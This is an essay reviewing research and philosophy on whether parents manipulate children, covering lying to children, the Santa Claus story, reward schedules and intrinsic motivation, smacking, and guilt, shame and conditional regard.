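Most of the evidence of harm comes from asking young adults to recall lies their parents told them. Santos, Zanette and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood*, gave 50 female undergraduates a list of 16 lies about food, leaving places, misbehaviour and money. Each woman scored one point for every category in which she remembered at least one lie. Women with higher scores lied to their parents more often, but the score explained only 8% of the variation in how often they lied. They also tended to report more psychological problems. Once the researchers accounted for the women's current lying, remembered lies no longer clearly predicted anxiety, depression or aggression, but still explained a further 7% of the variation in antisocial traits.

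All of these estimates are rough because the study had only 50 participants. The scoring is also crude, since a mother who threatened once to call the police counts the same as one who made the threat every week.

Larger studies found similar patterns. Setoh and colleagues (2020), in *Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes*, surveyed 379 young adults in Singapore. Those who remembered their parents telling more lies deceived their parents more and were less well adjusted. Dodd and Malm (2021), in *Effects of Parenting by Lying in Childhood on Adult Lying*, questioned 206 American students. Those who remembered more lies trusted their parents less and had more stress and anxiety. The links were modest, with standardised coefficients of -0.20 for trust, 0.29 for stress and 0.31 for anxiety (1 would be a perfect match).

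Low, Kyeong and Setoh (2024), in *Parenting by lying and children's lying to parents*, avoided relying on distant memories by surveying 564 pairs of parents and children in Singapore when the children were 11 or 12. They asked the children whether their parents had said things like "Finish all your food, or you'll grow up to be short", and whether they believed such statements. Children who heard more lies meant to make them behave lied more to their parents. With white lies, such as undeserved praise, this link appeared only among children who did not fully believe them.

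The researchers had expected a child's disbelief to matter, because a child who spots a lie can use it to learn when lying is acceptable. If they are right, the lies that fool a child completely may do the least to make her dishonest. Such a lie could then wrong a child without making her dishonest.

### What recall and correlation cannot show

We can't tell from these studies whether the lies caused the problems. Adults' memories of childhood are generally unreliable. Also, someone who gets on badly with their mother has more reason to remember her lies, and may be anxious or secretive because of the bad relationship. Surveying children while they still live at home relies less on old memories but does not remove this second problem.

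Parents and children also share many traits. A father with little self-control may lie whenever he loses patience, and his daughter may be impulsive because she inherited the tendency or because she grew up in a chaotic home. Lying may also come with other parenting habits. Among 308 Dutch parents in *Parental lying and parental control*, those who told more lies to get compliance also controlled their children's behaviour more strictly. If their children turn out troubled, the cause could be the strictness rather than the lying.

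The causation could also run the other way, with children's behavior leading parents to lie. A boy who refuses to leave every playground and lies about his homework gives his parents many more occasions for empty threats than an easy-going sister does. Santos and colleagues propose that parents' lies lead children to lie, and that this lying leads to other problems. But they measured everything at the same time, so their data would also fit several other orders of events.

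Roza, Lucieer and colleagues (2024) found only 23 empirical papers for their systematic review, *Parental lying to children*. They criticised the field for defining parental lying narrowly and looking mainly for bad effects. There appears to be no meta-analysis yet, and pooling studies with these weaknesses would not fix them.

### Experiments and a long-term study

An experiment can settle the direction of cause and effect. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes a 2014 experiment in which Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested 186 children aged 3 to 7. An experimenter told about half of them that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then admitted that this was a ruse to get them to come and play a game. The experimenter simply invited the others to play. The children had to identify hidden toys by their sounds. When a piece of Beethoven came on,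 which matched no toy, the experimenter asked them not to peek and left the room for 90 seconds.

Among the five- to seven-year-olds, about 60% of those who had heard no lie peeked, and about 60% of the peekers lied about it. Of those who had heard the candy lie, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of the peekers lied. So about 36% of the first group both peeked and lied, compared with around 70% of the second. The candy lie made no difference among the three- and four-year-olds.

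The experimenter was a stranger who confessed within minutes, unlike a parent whose lie goes undiscovered for years. In Science News' *Telling kids lies may teach them to lie*, Carver said a parent's lie could matter less, because of the long history of trust, or hurt more, because the parent is so important. She guessed it would matter less. The children may also have sensibly judged that they did not owe the truth to someone who had just lied to them.

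A later experiment, *When parents lie*, randomly assigned 105 parents to tell either a polite lie or the truth about an experimenter's drawing while their child, aged four to eight, listened. The experimenter then gave the child a disappointing present. The parent's lie had no detectable effect on whether the child politely lied about liking it. With only about 50 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested whether children copy a polite lie told to somebody else, not how they react when a parent deceives them.

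The best evidence on everyday lies comes from *Observed Parental Lying and Prospective Associations with Child Lying*, which used direct observation instead of relying on anyone's memory of the lies. Researchers watched 801 parents manage their three-year-olds during three laboratory tasks, and 94% told at least one lie, though few lied often. The lies told to influence behaviour did not predict the child's own lying at four, or emotional and behavioural problems at five. Children whose parents made false promises or exaggerated the rewards of behaving well showed slightly fewer callous traits at nine, but this was one of many associations the researchers tested, so it is weak grounds for making false promises.

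This study makes it less likely that an occasional lie told to make a toddler behave does any damage. We can learn much less from it about a child whose parents tell her every day that they will abandon her, since few parents lied often in the laboratory, where they probably behave better. It also measured lies told to three-year-olds, and Hays and Carver found no effect at that age either. Older children are better at detecting a parent's lies, and nobody has yet followed them in the same way.

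### Santa Claus

The Santa Claus story is a good test case because parents tell it for the child's pleasure, keep it up for years and expect the child to find out. According to *Debunking the Santa myth* (2024), children stop believing at around eight on average, though the age varies a lot. The researchers interviewed 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 44 of their parents, and surveyed 383 adults about their own childhoods. Most had heard something from other people that helped end their belief.

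Some children also reason their way out of believing in Santa. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported on a study that linked children's growing understanding of what is physically possible to the questions they would ask Santa, such as how he fits into chimneys. The study was correlational, and a probing question is only an indirect sign of doubt.

Finding out the truth about Santa upsets some children, but usually not for long. Most of the children in the 2024 study still fully trusted their parents, according to Motherly's *Discovering the truth about Santa not as damaging to kids*. Rianne Kok, who led the Dutch interview study, has found much the same with Sinterklaas, the Dutch counterpart of Santa. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Sinterklaas*, she says that between a third and a half of children report having been a little angry or sad, and that one in five doubted for a while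 whether they could still trust adults. Her research has found no lasting harm, but even temporary doubt of this kind is a harm.

Critics of the Santa story object to more than hurt feelings. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson complains that parents use bad evidence and ridiculous explanations to keep children believing in Santa. In *Should parents tell kids the truth about Santa?*, Johnson (2015) also asks whether it is a problem that children thank Santa for presents their parents bought, and whether the story really encourages imagination. Philosophy Now's *Perpetuating the Santa Deception* adds that parents have a duty to educate, and that the lie makes it harder for children to judge whom to believe. The Prindle Institute (2016), drawing on Sissela Bok's work on lying, argues that a lie should be a last resort. The Santa story isn't one, since parents can make Christmas exciting in other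 ways.

Defenders of the Santa story reply that critics misunderstand its purpose. Kuznets, in *Santa and the truth about lying*, argues that blanket rules against lying ignore its social and developmental uses. Another essay in Philosophy Now urges readers to become Santa's "faithful helpers". This suggests seeing Santa as a game that children first enjoy as an audience and later help to run, perhaps for a younger sibling. In The Conversation's *Lies about Santa*, a developmental scientist regards both believing in Santa and working out the truth as achievements worth celebrating.

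The comparison with a game fits the older child but not the younger one. Millum defends fantasy play because children can tell pretence from reality very early, so make-believe doesn't deceive them, but he finds the Santa lie hard to justify. A five-year-old who thinks a real man will read her letter is not yet pretending. Joining in at nine doesn't change what her parents were doing when she was five. On the trickery account, they were manipulating her, however kindly.

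How serious this is depends mostly on what the parents do when the child starts to doubt. If she asks how Santa gets round the world in a night and they ask her what she thinks, they leave her free to work it out. If they fake reindeer footprints to restore her belief, they work against the reasoning that would show her it is a game, and Johnson's complaint about bad evidence is fair.

Using Santa to enforce good behaviour is harder to defend, because it turns the story into a false threat. Dutch children leave out a shoe for Sinterklaas to fill. Kok otherwise tells parents to do what feels right for their child, but advises them not to threaten children with an empty shoe.

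## Do rewards and punishments manipulate a child?

A parent can steer a child without lying. Sticker charts, pocket money for chores and five minutes on the naughty step all attach consequences to what the child does. Psychologists call learning from such consequences operant conditioning. Some forms of it depend on the child not understanding how they work.

### How a sticker chart works

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes an action more frequent. It can add something pleasant, such as a sticker, or remove something unpleasant, as when a father stops nagging once his daughter picks up her toothbrush. Punishment is any consequence that makes an action less frequent, either by adding something unpleasant, such as a telling-off, or by removing something pleasant, such as a favourite toy. Both definitions depend on the effect, so a sticker that the child ignores is not reinforcement.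 Extinction is the decline of a learned action after the reinforcement stops.

A schedule is the rule for which actions earn the reward. On a fixed schedule, the reward comes after every action or after a set number of actions. On a variable schedule, the number of actions needed changes unpredictably around an average.

Suppose a father wants his six-year-old daughter to brush her teeth every night. He rewards her with stickers for 30 nights, then stops without telling her.

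| Schedule | Stickers in 30 nights | What she can notice after the stickers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 30 | Something has changed on the very first night |
| Every third time | 10 | Nothing looks wrong until the third night |
| Unpredictably, with a one-in-three chance each night | About 10 | Even eight nights without a sticker could be bad luck (a 4% chance) |

One explanation of persistence, described in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, is that a learner gives up after a certain number of expected rewards fail to arrive. Suppose the girl gives up after missing three stickers she expected. Once the stickers stop, she will brush for three more nights if she used to get one every night, and for about nine if she got one every third night on average. On this explanation, her persistence depends on how rare the stickers were, not on whether she could predict them. Other explanations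 hold that learners who are rewarded only some of the time get used to carrying on through disappointment. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that unpredictable schedules in particular produce behaviour that is hard to extinguish.

Most of this evidence comes from animals, but *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* (De Meyer, Beckers and colleagues, 2019) tested 111 children aged 8 to 12, nearly half of whom had ADHD. Each child had to work out which of ten coloured balls on a touchscreen was correct. Some children got a sweet for every correct press, and others got one unpredictably, for about one correct press in five. The rest started with a sweet every time and moved gradually to about one in five. Nobody told the children the schedule. After 20 sweets the rewards stopped without warning, and the researchers counted correct presses over the next two minutes.

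Children who had received a sweet every time made 7 correct presses on average, compared with 19.6 for those on the unpredictable schedule and 19.4 for those on the gradual one. The first group did hardly better than guessing, since they pressed about 53 balls and would have hit the right one about five times by chance. Children with and without ADHD behaved similarly.

But children on the unpredictable schedule learned the right answer more slowly. They needed 364 presses to earn their 20 sweets, compared with 81 for children who got a sweet for every correct press and 196 for those on the gradual schedule. This extra practice may explain some of their persistence. The experiment also had no group that got a sweet after every fifth correct press, so we can't tell whether rarity or unpredictability made the difference. We also can't infer much about months of brushing teeth from two minutes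 of pressing balls.

Parents often set up variable schedules by accident. A boy whines for sweets at the checkout, and his tired father gives in about one time in five. This teaches the boy to keep whining, because it rewards him on much the same schedule as in the experiment.

### When is a schedule manipulative?

Imagine the father announces his rule: one sticker for every night she brushes, and ten stickers for a trip to the swimming pool. His daughter can understand this, hold him to it and complain that ten is too many. He has given her an extra reason to brush and shown her what it is. This wouldn't count as manipulation on either the hidden-influence account or the trickery account. It isn't quite persuasion either, because the swimming pool has nothing to do with why teeth need brushing. But the trip is a real reason for her to brush, much as wages are a real reason to go to work,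 even if Renzo might object that she is doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

On the pressure account, whether a parent manipulates her depends on what she would have had anyway. A trip to the pool is something extra, so refusing leaves her no worse off. "No bedtime story unless you brush" takes away something she normally gets, so she loses out by refusing. The difference can become unclear over time, because after a month of stickers a night without one may feel like a penalty.

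Suppose the father keeps his plan to himself. He has read that unpredictable rewards make children persist, so he hands out surprise stickers for a month and then stops without telling his daughter, hoping that she will keep brushing in case another one comes. This plan is a trick as well as hidden, because it depends on her believing that stickers are still available when he knows they are not. Greenspan's psychology professor was also on a hidden schedule when his class trained him out of his favourite corner by looking attentive.

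The father's plan is not manipulative merely because the rewards are unpredictable. He could let his daughter roll a die each night after brushing and give her a sticker for a five or a six. She would then know that her odds were still one in three, and he could tell her when the game was over. (An open gamble can still exploit a weakness, as slot machines do.) The experiment with the coloured balls doesn't show how much children would persist if they were told these things, because the children in it did not know that the sweets had stopped. If most of the extra persistence comes from waiting for a reward that will never arrive, a parent can get it only by hiding from the child that the rewards have stopped.

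A parent can announce a rule and still manipulate a child by hiding what the rule is for. The psychologist Mark Lepper found that when adults tell children they must do one activity to earn another, the reward becomes more attractive and the required activity less so, according to *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*. A mother could therefore tell her son that he may read for ten minutes only after he has tidied his room, in order to make reading seem like a treat. The rule is open, but like the parent who asks about coats, she hides her reason for it, and the rule might well stop working if she told him. She wants to change what he enjoys as well as how he behaves.

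### Does a reward change what a child wants?

A child can brush her teeth every night for stickers without caring about her teeth. By 1971, behaviourists had shown in hundreds of studies that rewards make an action more frequent, and that its frequency returns to the earlier level some time after the rewards end. They had paid less attention to people who already enjoyed an activity before being rewarded for it. If a reward changed what those people wanted, they might end up doing the activity less than they had before the reward.

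In 1973, Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this at a nursery school. They picked the children who had shown the most interest in drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, roughly half as much as the children in the other two groups. Drawing in order to get the certificate seems to have reduced their interest, since children who received it as a surprise drew about as much as those who received nothing.

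*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this kind. Most measured how long people continued an interesting activity when they were free to stop, and many also recorded how interesting people said it was. The table gives the difference between rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Figures in brackets are too close to zero to rule out chance.

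| Type of reward | Free choice | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Unexpected prize or money | (0.01) | (0.05) |
| Expected, but not for doing the activity | (-0.14) | (0.21) |
| For taking part in the activity | -0.40 | -0.15 |
| For finishing it | -0.36 | -0.17 |
| For doing it well | -0.28 | (-0.01) |

Prizes and money reduced children's free-choice activity more than students' (-0.39 compared with -0.27). Praise clearly increased it among students but not among children. Free-choice activity fell most, by 0.88, when rewards depended on performance and people received less than the full reward.

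Deci and colleagues explain these results by how people interpret a reward. People lose interest if the reward feels like an attempt to control them, but may gain interest if it mainly tells them that they are good at something. Three small studies of praise fit this explanation. Telling people plainly that they had done well raised their motivation by 0.66 compared with no feedback, while praise with a hint of pressure, such as "just as you should", lowered it by 0.44.

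The loss of interest was at least as large in studies that tested children more than a week later as in studies that tested them immediately. But nearly all the experiments gave rewards in a single session. Only two studies with proper comparison groups gave them over several sessions, with nine rewarded participants in total, so these experiments can't establish what a sticker chart does over six months.

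In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had drawn a much more positive conclusion from about 100 studies. They defended it against several critics in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), arguing that rewards do harm only under very limited conditions that are easy to avoid. The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions do. Cameron and Pierce also found that prizes and money reduced free-choice activity, by 0.21 compared with Deci's 0.34, though they found no effect on reported interest.

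Deci's team blamed the difference partly on boring tasks, which Cameron and Pierce had averaged together with interesting ones. In studies that compared the two directly, rewards reduced free-choice activity by 0.68 for interesting tasks and had no clear effect for boring ones. But when Deci's team added the boring tasks to their own analysis, the overall effect of prizes and money only shrank from -0.34 to -0.30. They attributed the rest of the difference to studies that Cameron and Pierce had missed and to errors in Cameron and Pierce's methods. Cameron replied in 2001 with a fourth analysis. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) answered in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that it seemed to repeat the errors of the first three.

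*The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance*, published in 2026, still cites meta-analyses on both sides of the argument. The finding about boring tasks is probably the most useful for parents. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation* points out that almost all the experiments used simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, and the best-known ones deliberately chose interesting activities or children who were already interested. Lepper later said that rewards are neither good nor bad, and that a parent should first ask whether the child's own interest matters for the task, which it may not for taking out the rubbish. A sticker chart for brushing teeth therefore risks little, but paying a child who loves reading for each book she finishes is riskier. A parent who spoils her pleasure in this way has harmed her, but on most accounts has not manipulated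 her, because the parent was not trying to change what she enjoys.

### What trials of parent training find

Behavioural parent training teaches parents to give clear instructions, praise or reward good behaviour, and respond to bad behaviour with mild penalties such as time-out (a few minutes away from attention and toys). *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* describes most programmes, taken as a whole, as moderately effective. For children with ADHD, De Meyer and colleagues report that training reduces defiance and helps with emotional, social and school life. It improves the core symptoms less than medication does, and its long-term effects are limited.

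Researchers are less certain which parts of the package work. In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues compared 77 evaluations of parent training. Programmes that taught time-out and consistency tended to have larger effects, as did those that had parents practise with their own child. Patty Leijten and colleagues found in 2019 that programmes teaching praise and logical consequences, such as clearing up one's own mess, also did better. These comparisons are only suggestive, because programmes that include time-out differ from the others in many ways. They also don't show how much a sticker chart adds on its own.

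The trials mostly measure children's behaviour, often through parents' reports. A programme could succeed by this measure without changing what the child wants. This may be why praise looks better in these trials than in the motivation experiments, which tested whether children chose to continue with a puzzle after the praise had ended.

### Physical punishment

Smacking openly uses pain to stop what a child is doing, so it is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The psychologist Jorge Cuartas, writing in BOLD, accepts that it may stop a behaviour in the moment, largely because children fear pain, but its later effects are disputed.

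In a 2025 meta-analysis of research from 92 low- and middle-income countries, Cuartas and colleagues tested some scholars' suggestion that physical punishment does less harm where it is common and considered normal. According to NYU Steinhardt, where Cuartas works, physical punishment was associated with worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes, including mental health, school performance and children's relationships with their parents. It had no link with the other three (cognitive skills, motor skills and child labour). The university counted 195 studies, while Cuartas later gave the number as 189.

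In a BMJ editorial, *Physical punishment of children*, Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence of harm is clear and that every country should ban the practice. They report that British children whose parents had physically punished them in early childhood were 35% more likely to say, at 14, that they had hit or shoved someone.

As in the studies of parental lying, these links may not be causal. Difficult children may provoke more smacking, and parents who smack may differ from others in many ways. A randomised trial would settle the matter, but Heilmann and colleagues say it would be unethical. Researchers ran four randomised trials decades ago, with four to nine mothers and children in each group. PsyPost's *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials* describes a reassessment that found a high risk of bias in three of them. In the oldest, from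 1981, the children in the spanking group also spent much longer in time-out, which could explain why they became more cooperative.

Other study designs give better evidence of cause without an experiment. Some researchers compare the same child at different times, so constant features of the child or family can't explain the changes they find. Others study twins whose parents treat them differently. Because identical twins share both, genes and home can't explain why the more harshly treated twin behaves worse. But that twin's behaviour may have provoked the harsher treatment, and harsh parenting includes more than smacking. Heilmann and colleagues think these studies show that physical punishment does harm.

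Robert Larzelere and colleagues disagree. They reanalysed studies that follow children over time, controlled for the children's initial behaviour, and found trivial effects, if any. In PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development*, Larzelere compares smacking with a stay in hospital. People who have been in hospital tend to have worse health than people who haven't, but the hospital did not make them ill. He concludes that smacking causes harm only when parents do it too often, too severely or out of meanness. His group reported to the Association for Psychological Science (2023) that open-handed smacking predicted reductions in aggression better than four other responses did. *Physical punishment of children by US parents* reports that Christopher Ferguson, in an earlier meta-analysis, also called the long-term harms "trivial to small".

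Adjusting for earlier behaviour can remove false signs of harm, but it can also hide real harm. If smacking at two made a boy aggressive by three, a study that starts when he is three and adjusts for his aggression will miss that effect. The average effect of occasional, mild smacking is probably small, and its exact size is uncertain. But the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker still, and Larzelere himself advises parents to prefer milder methods where possible. That makes smacking hard to defend, since a parent who hurts a child on purpose needs good reason to think it will help.

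### Managing children or building habits?

Alfie Kohn, an American writer on education, argues in *Punished by Rewards* (1993) that rewards and punishments are both ways of doing things to children instead of working with them. A girl who won't go to bed may be frightened of the dark or just not tired, and a sticker can get her into bed without anyone finding out which. AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* lists Kohn among the writers who predict doom for teachers who use rewards, and places the truth between their view and that of writers who consider rewards harmless or helpful.

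Kohn's psychological case is too sweeping, because rewards seem to do little damage when the task is dull. But his moral objection does not depend on those experiments. Even if stickers worked perfectly, the parent would still be managing the girl's behaviour instead of asking her what was wrong. This is the complaint that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate. It applies most clearly to a reward schedule hidden from the child, and much less to a chart whose rules the child helped to set and can argue about.

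Aristotle suggests a reply in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he holds that people become just by doing just acts, and that argument has little effect on listeners whose habits have not prepared them for it. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat, in a 1980 essay on Aristotle, explained that learners first grasp that certain acts are good and only later understand why, partly by coming to enjoy those acts. A four-year-old who grabs toys may not yet see the point of a speech about fairness. If stickers get her to share for a few weeks, she may discover that games go better when everyone has a turn, and the speech will then make sense to her. On this view, consistent incentives give the child the experience she will need in order to reason, rather than taking the place of reasoning with her.

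The reply is plausible, but it assumes that the child's pleasure in the sticker will become pleasure in sharing, and the experiments offer little sign of this. Promised prizes tended to reduce interest in enjoyable activities and did not clearly create interest in dull ones. Those experiments were short, though, and habits can take months to form. Consistent rewards also have a drawback, since the children who got a sweet every time gave up soonest when the sweets ran out. Gradually making the rewards less frequent avoided this problem in the experiment, and a parent can do this openly by explaining that stickers will come less often now that brushing is easy.

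The Aristotelian defence therefore justifies incentives only if they are temporary and the parent also explains the reasons for the behaviour. A father who relies on it should be telling his six-year-old about tooth decay while he is still using the reward chart.

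## When does a parent's use of love, guilt or shame become manipulation?

Parents also reward and punish children by giving or withholding affection. A father who doesn't use stickers as rewards can still hug his daughter when she brushes her teeth and go quiet when she refuses. He can also make her feel guilty or ashamed.

Suppose a six-year-old girl pushes her little brother off his scooter and he grazes his knee. Her parent might respond in any of these ways:

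| Method | What the parent might say |
|---|---|
| Induction | "He's crying because you pushed him and his knee hurts." |
| Guilt out of proportion | "You've ruined the whole day, after everything I do for you." |
| Shaming | "What a nasty little girl you are." |
| Withdrawal of love | "Don't come to me for a cuddle. I don't want you near me." |
| Conditional regard | "Now that you've said sorry, you're my lovely girl again." |

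Induction is the psychologist Martin Hoffman's term for discipline that points out how an act affected someone else. Conditional regard is a pattern over time of giving a child more affection when she complies, or less when she doesn't. A single remark can only be an example of this pattern. Giving less affection, or withdrawing love, is the harsher of its two forms.

### Guilt that fits and guilt that doesn't

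Induction is hard to call manipulation on any of the main accounts. The girl did hurt her brother, and feeling bad about it draws her attention to something that matters. Her parent is open about this and neither threatens nor imposes a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that making an adult feel guilty about preferring a seriously immoral option may not be manipulative.

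"You've ruined the whole day" is different, because the parent is trying to make her feel worse than a grazed knee warrants. That is trickery even if what the parent says about their sacrifices is true, since those sacrifices have nothing to do with the scooter. By Noggle's standard, a parent who is angry enough to believe, for a minute, that the day really is ruined isn't manipulating her. Here too it seems better to ask what the parent could easily have noticed.

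When a girl pushes her brother and a parent calls her a nasty little girl, the parent shifts the blame from what she did to what she is. One push is poor evidence that she is nasty, and most parents who say this don't believe it. Shaming also gives her a problem she can do little about, whereas she could help make up for the push by fetching a plaster for her brother's knee.

When a parent threatens to withdraw love from a daughter, whether this is trickery or pressure depends on whether the parent means it. If the parent would comfort her as soon as she cried, the threat is empty and works by trickery. If the parent really will stay cold until she apologises, it is pressure, which people call emotional blackmail when it happens between adults. The girl can usually see what is going on, so the hidden-influence account has the same problem here as it has with nagging.

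### Why the threat weighs more for a child

A child depends on her parents and cannot leave them, so the threat of losing their affection puts more pressure on her than a friend's sulk puts on an adult. She also has little experience for judging how serious the threat is. An adult knows that a friend's sulk will probably pass soon, but a small child may not know that her parent's will ever end, so an empty threat can frighten her as much as a real one. Words that would put only mild pressure on a friend could therefore come close to coercing a child.

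Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, adds another reason. It holds that people need to feel that they choose what they do and that they are close to people who accept them as they are. A parent who makes affection conditional forces the child to give up either some of her freedom to choose or some of that closeness. A friend's sulk rarely changes how an adult sees her own worth, but a child is still forming that view. If her parents' warmth depends on her behaviour, she may conclude that her worth does too, and then feel the pressure even when they are out of the room.

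### Measuring psychological control

Psychologists study most of these methods under the name psychological control. Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2010) describe it as parenting that intrudes on children's thoughts and feelings, typically through "manipulative" techniques such as guilt, shame and the withdrawal of love. The standard measure comes from Barber's *Parental psychological control* (1996), which distinguishes psychological control from behavioural control, such as rules and supervision.

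*Spanish validation of the Parental Psychological Control Scale* (Rodríguez-Menéndez, Inda-Caro and colleagues, 2021) describes how Barber built the questionnaire. He started with 16 statements about six kinds of behaviour: cutting off what the child says, dismissing her feelings, attacking her personally, making her feel guilty, withdrawing love, and being emotionally erratic. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together, and kept the eight statements that formed a single group. Young people rate how well each statement describes their mother or father. A typical one is that the parent is less friendly when the child doesn't see things the parent's way.

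The final eight statements no longer cover guilt as a separate area, although one about blaming the child for other people's problems comes close. Results from this scale are therefore better evidence about coldness and personal attacks than about guilt. In 2012 Barber and colleagues added a second scale, based on focus groups with young people in five cultures. It has one item on guilt and others on ridicule, invasion of privacy and unfavourable comparisons. It predicted adolescents' problems better than the first scale.

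In Barber's three original studies, some of which followed young people over time, psychological control consistently predicted depression and sometimes predicted delinquency. Behavioural control was related mainly to delinquency and similar problems. According to Rodríguez-Menéndez and colleagues, later researchers have linked scores on Barber's scale to low self-esteem, fear of failure and poor school results. A review from April 2026, *Antecedents and Child Quality-of-Life Outcomes of Parental Psychological Control*, also finds that the research generally points to harm, but reports inconsistent findings and gaps in the methods.

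A parent with a high score is not necessarily manipulative in the philosophers' sense, and may merely be bad-tempered. Because the scale records what the child noticed, it can also miss a parent who steers a child without the child realising.

### What conditional regard seems to do

Psychologists once disagreed about whether withdrawing love was a good way to bring up children. In 1957 Robert Sears, Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin reported evidence that it helped children adopt their parents' values. By 1970 Hoffman had concluded that its link with moral behaviour was inconsistent, and that the behaviour it produced tended to be rigid. A 1982 study found that very young children whose parents withdrew love were more likely both to comply and to avoid the parent.

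In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) asked 110 university students whether their parents' affection had depended on their hiding negative emotions, being considerate, doing well at school or doing well at sport. The students also said how often they now did these things and whether they felt an inner compulsion to do them.

People who remembered more conditional affection felt more compelled to do what their parents wanted, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.53. They also resented their parents more (0.13 to 0.51), and often said that the satisfaction of succeeding soon wore off. Conditional affection was only weakly related to how they actually behaved, with correlations of at most 0.32. For schoolwork the correlations were about zero, and students whose parents had made affection depend on good marks studied no harder than the others but resented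 their parents more.

In most of the analyses, the link between conditional affection and behaviour disappeared once the researchers accounted for inner compulsion. This suggests that the students did what their parents had wanted because they felt they had to. A defender of conditional affection could say that compulsion is only a stage, as Aristotle's learners do the right thing before they understand why it is right. Assor and colleagues reply that their participants were already at university, and that those whose parents' affection was more conditional reported no greater sense of choice, and in some areas less.

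A second study in the same paper covered three generations. Among 124 mothers, those who remembered their own parents' affection as depending on school success had somewhat lower self-esteem. Their daughters tended to describe these mothers' affection as conditional too (0.21 when the mothers were describing the grandmother, 0.36 for the grandfather). Because the researchers asked mothers and daughters separately, this result does not rest on one resentful person's memory, as the findings about the students might.

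*Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022) combined 31 samples totaling 11,404 participants. Many of the studies did not separate extra affection from withdrawn affection, so the first column of the table is not an average of the other two. Brackets again mark figures that chance could explain.

| Outcome | Conditional regard overall | Extra affection for complying | Less affection for not complying |
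|---|---|---|---|
| Inner compulsion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Self-esteem that depends on success | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.22 | (0.07) | 0.40 |
| Closeness to parents, friends or partners | -0.24 | -0.22 | -0.27 |

These links are modest. Even by the largest overall figure, conditional regard accounts for only about 11% of the variation in inner compulsion. The 0.40 correlation for depression is probably too high, because it comes from three samples and the two small ones pull it up. In the third, with almost 2,000 adolescents, the correlation was 0.27.

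Still, it makes sense that the two halves of conditional regard, withdrawing affection and giving extra affection, would affect children differently. Withdrawn affection feels like rejection, so it may make a child sad or resentful. Extra affection feels more like support, so the child is readier to take on the parent's demand but then feels driven by it. *The emotional and academic consequences of parental conditional regard* (Roth, Assor and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern among Israeli 15-year-olds, with withdrawn affection associated mainly with resentment and extra affection with compulsion. Teenagers whose parents explained their reasons and took their views seriously were more likely to feel that they had a choice.

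### Do difficult children provoke it?

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, as it is for lying and smacking. Haines and Schutte accept that a child's depression may make a parent colder, and that shared genes may make the correlations larger than the real effect of conditional regard.

Studies that follow families over time can show whether a parent's conditional affection comes before a child's problems or after them. Haines and Schutte found few such studies, but the ones they cite suggest that each may increase the other. In a 2020 study, researchers first asked mothers about their attitudes during pregnancy. The mothers' conditional regard predicted how their children later coped with failure at preschool age. An unborn child can't have provoked those attitudes, although shared genes could still explain part of the result.

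Circumstances outside the family may also affect how much parents use psychological control. Trang and Yates (2022) found that neighbourhood risks predicted an increase in mothers' psychological control of boys but a decrease for girls. The analysis was exploratory, so this difference needs confirming.

Causation probably runs both ways, but nobody yet knows how much of it runs from parent to child. A trial could help settle this by training some parents to make their affection less conditional, then comparing their children with those of untrained parents. A parent's coldness may be more understandable when the child provokes it, but it is still pressure if the parent uses it to get obedience.

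### Guilt and shame in Chinese and Korean families

Rudy and Halgunseth (2005) and Fung and Lau (2012) argue that guilt and shame do less harm, or even some good, in cultures that put the family before the individual. In their view, if a boy hits another child and his mother tells him that his behavior hurts her, he stops because he wants to repair the bond with her, and he takes her words as a normal sign that she cares about how he turns out.

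*The Two Facet Model of Parental Psychological Control* (2026) responds by dividing psychological control into two parts, emotional manipulation and intrusion into matters that are the child's own business. Stopping a child from hitting isn't intrusive in any culture, so the example can't show that psychological control is harmless. Cultures do differ over what counts as the child's business. The older questionnaires also mix the two parts. For instance, the statement about a parent being less friendly when the child disagrees covers both.

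The researchers measured the two parts separately among 354 pupils at a middle school in Seoul. Most of the pupils thought that matters such as friendships and career plans should be up to them. Yet when asked how often a parent could legitimately decide instead, more pupils answered "always" than gave any other answer. Pupils whose parents made more of these decisions were more anxious, but they weren't more depressed and didn't have lower self-esteem. Those whose parents used more guilt, shame and coldness were more anxious and more depressed, and had lower self-esteem. The study covered only one school, in a poor district, but it suggests that culture affects how children respond to interference more than how they respond to emotional pressure.

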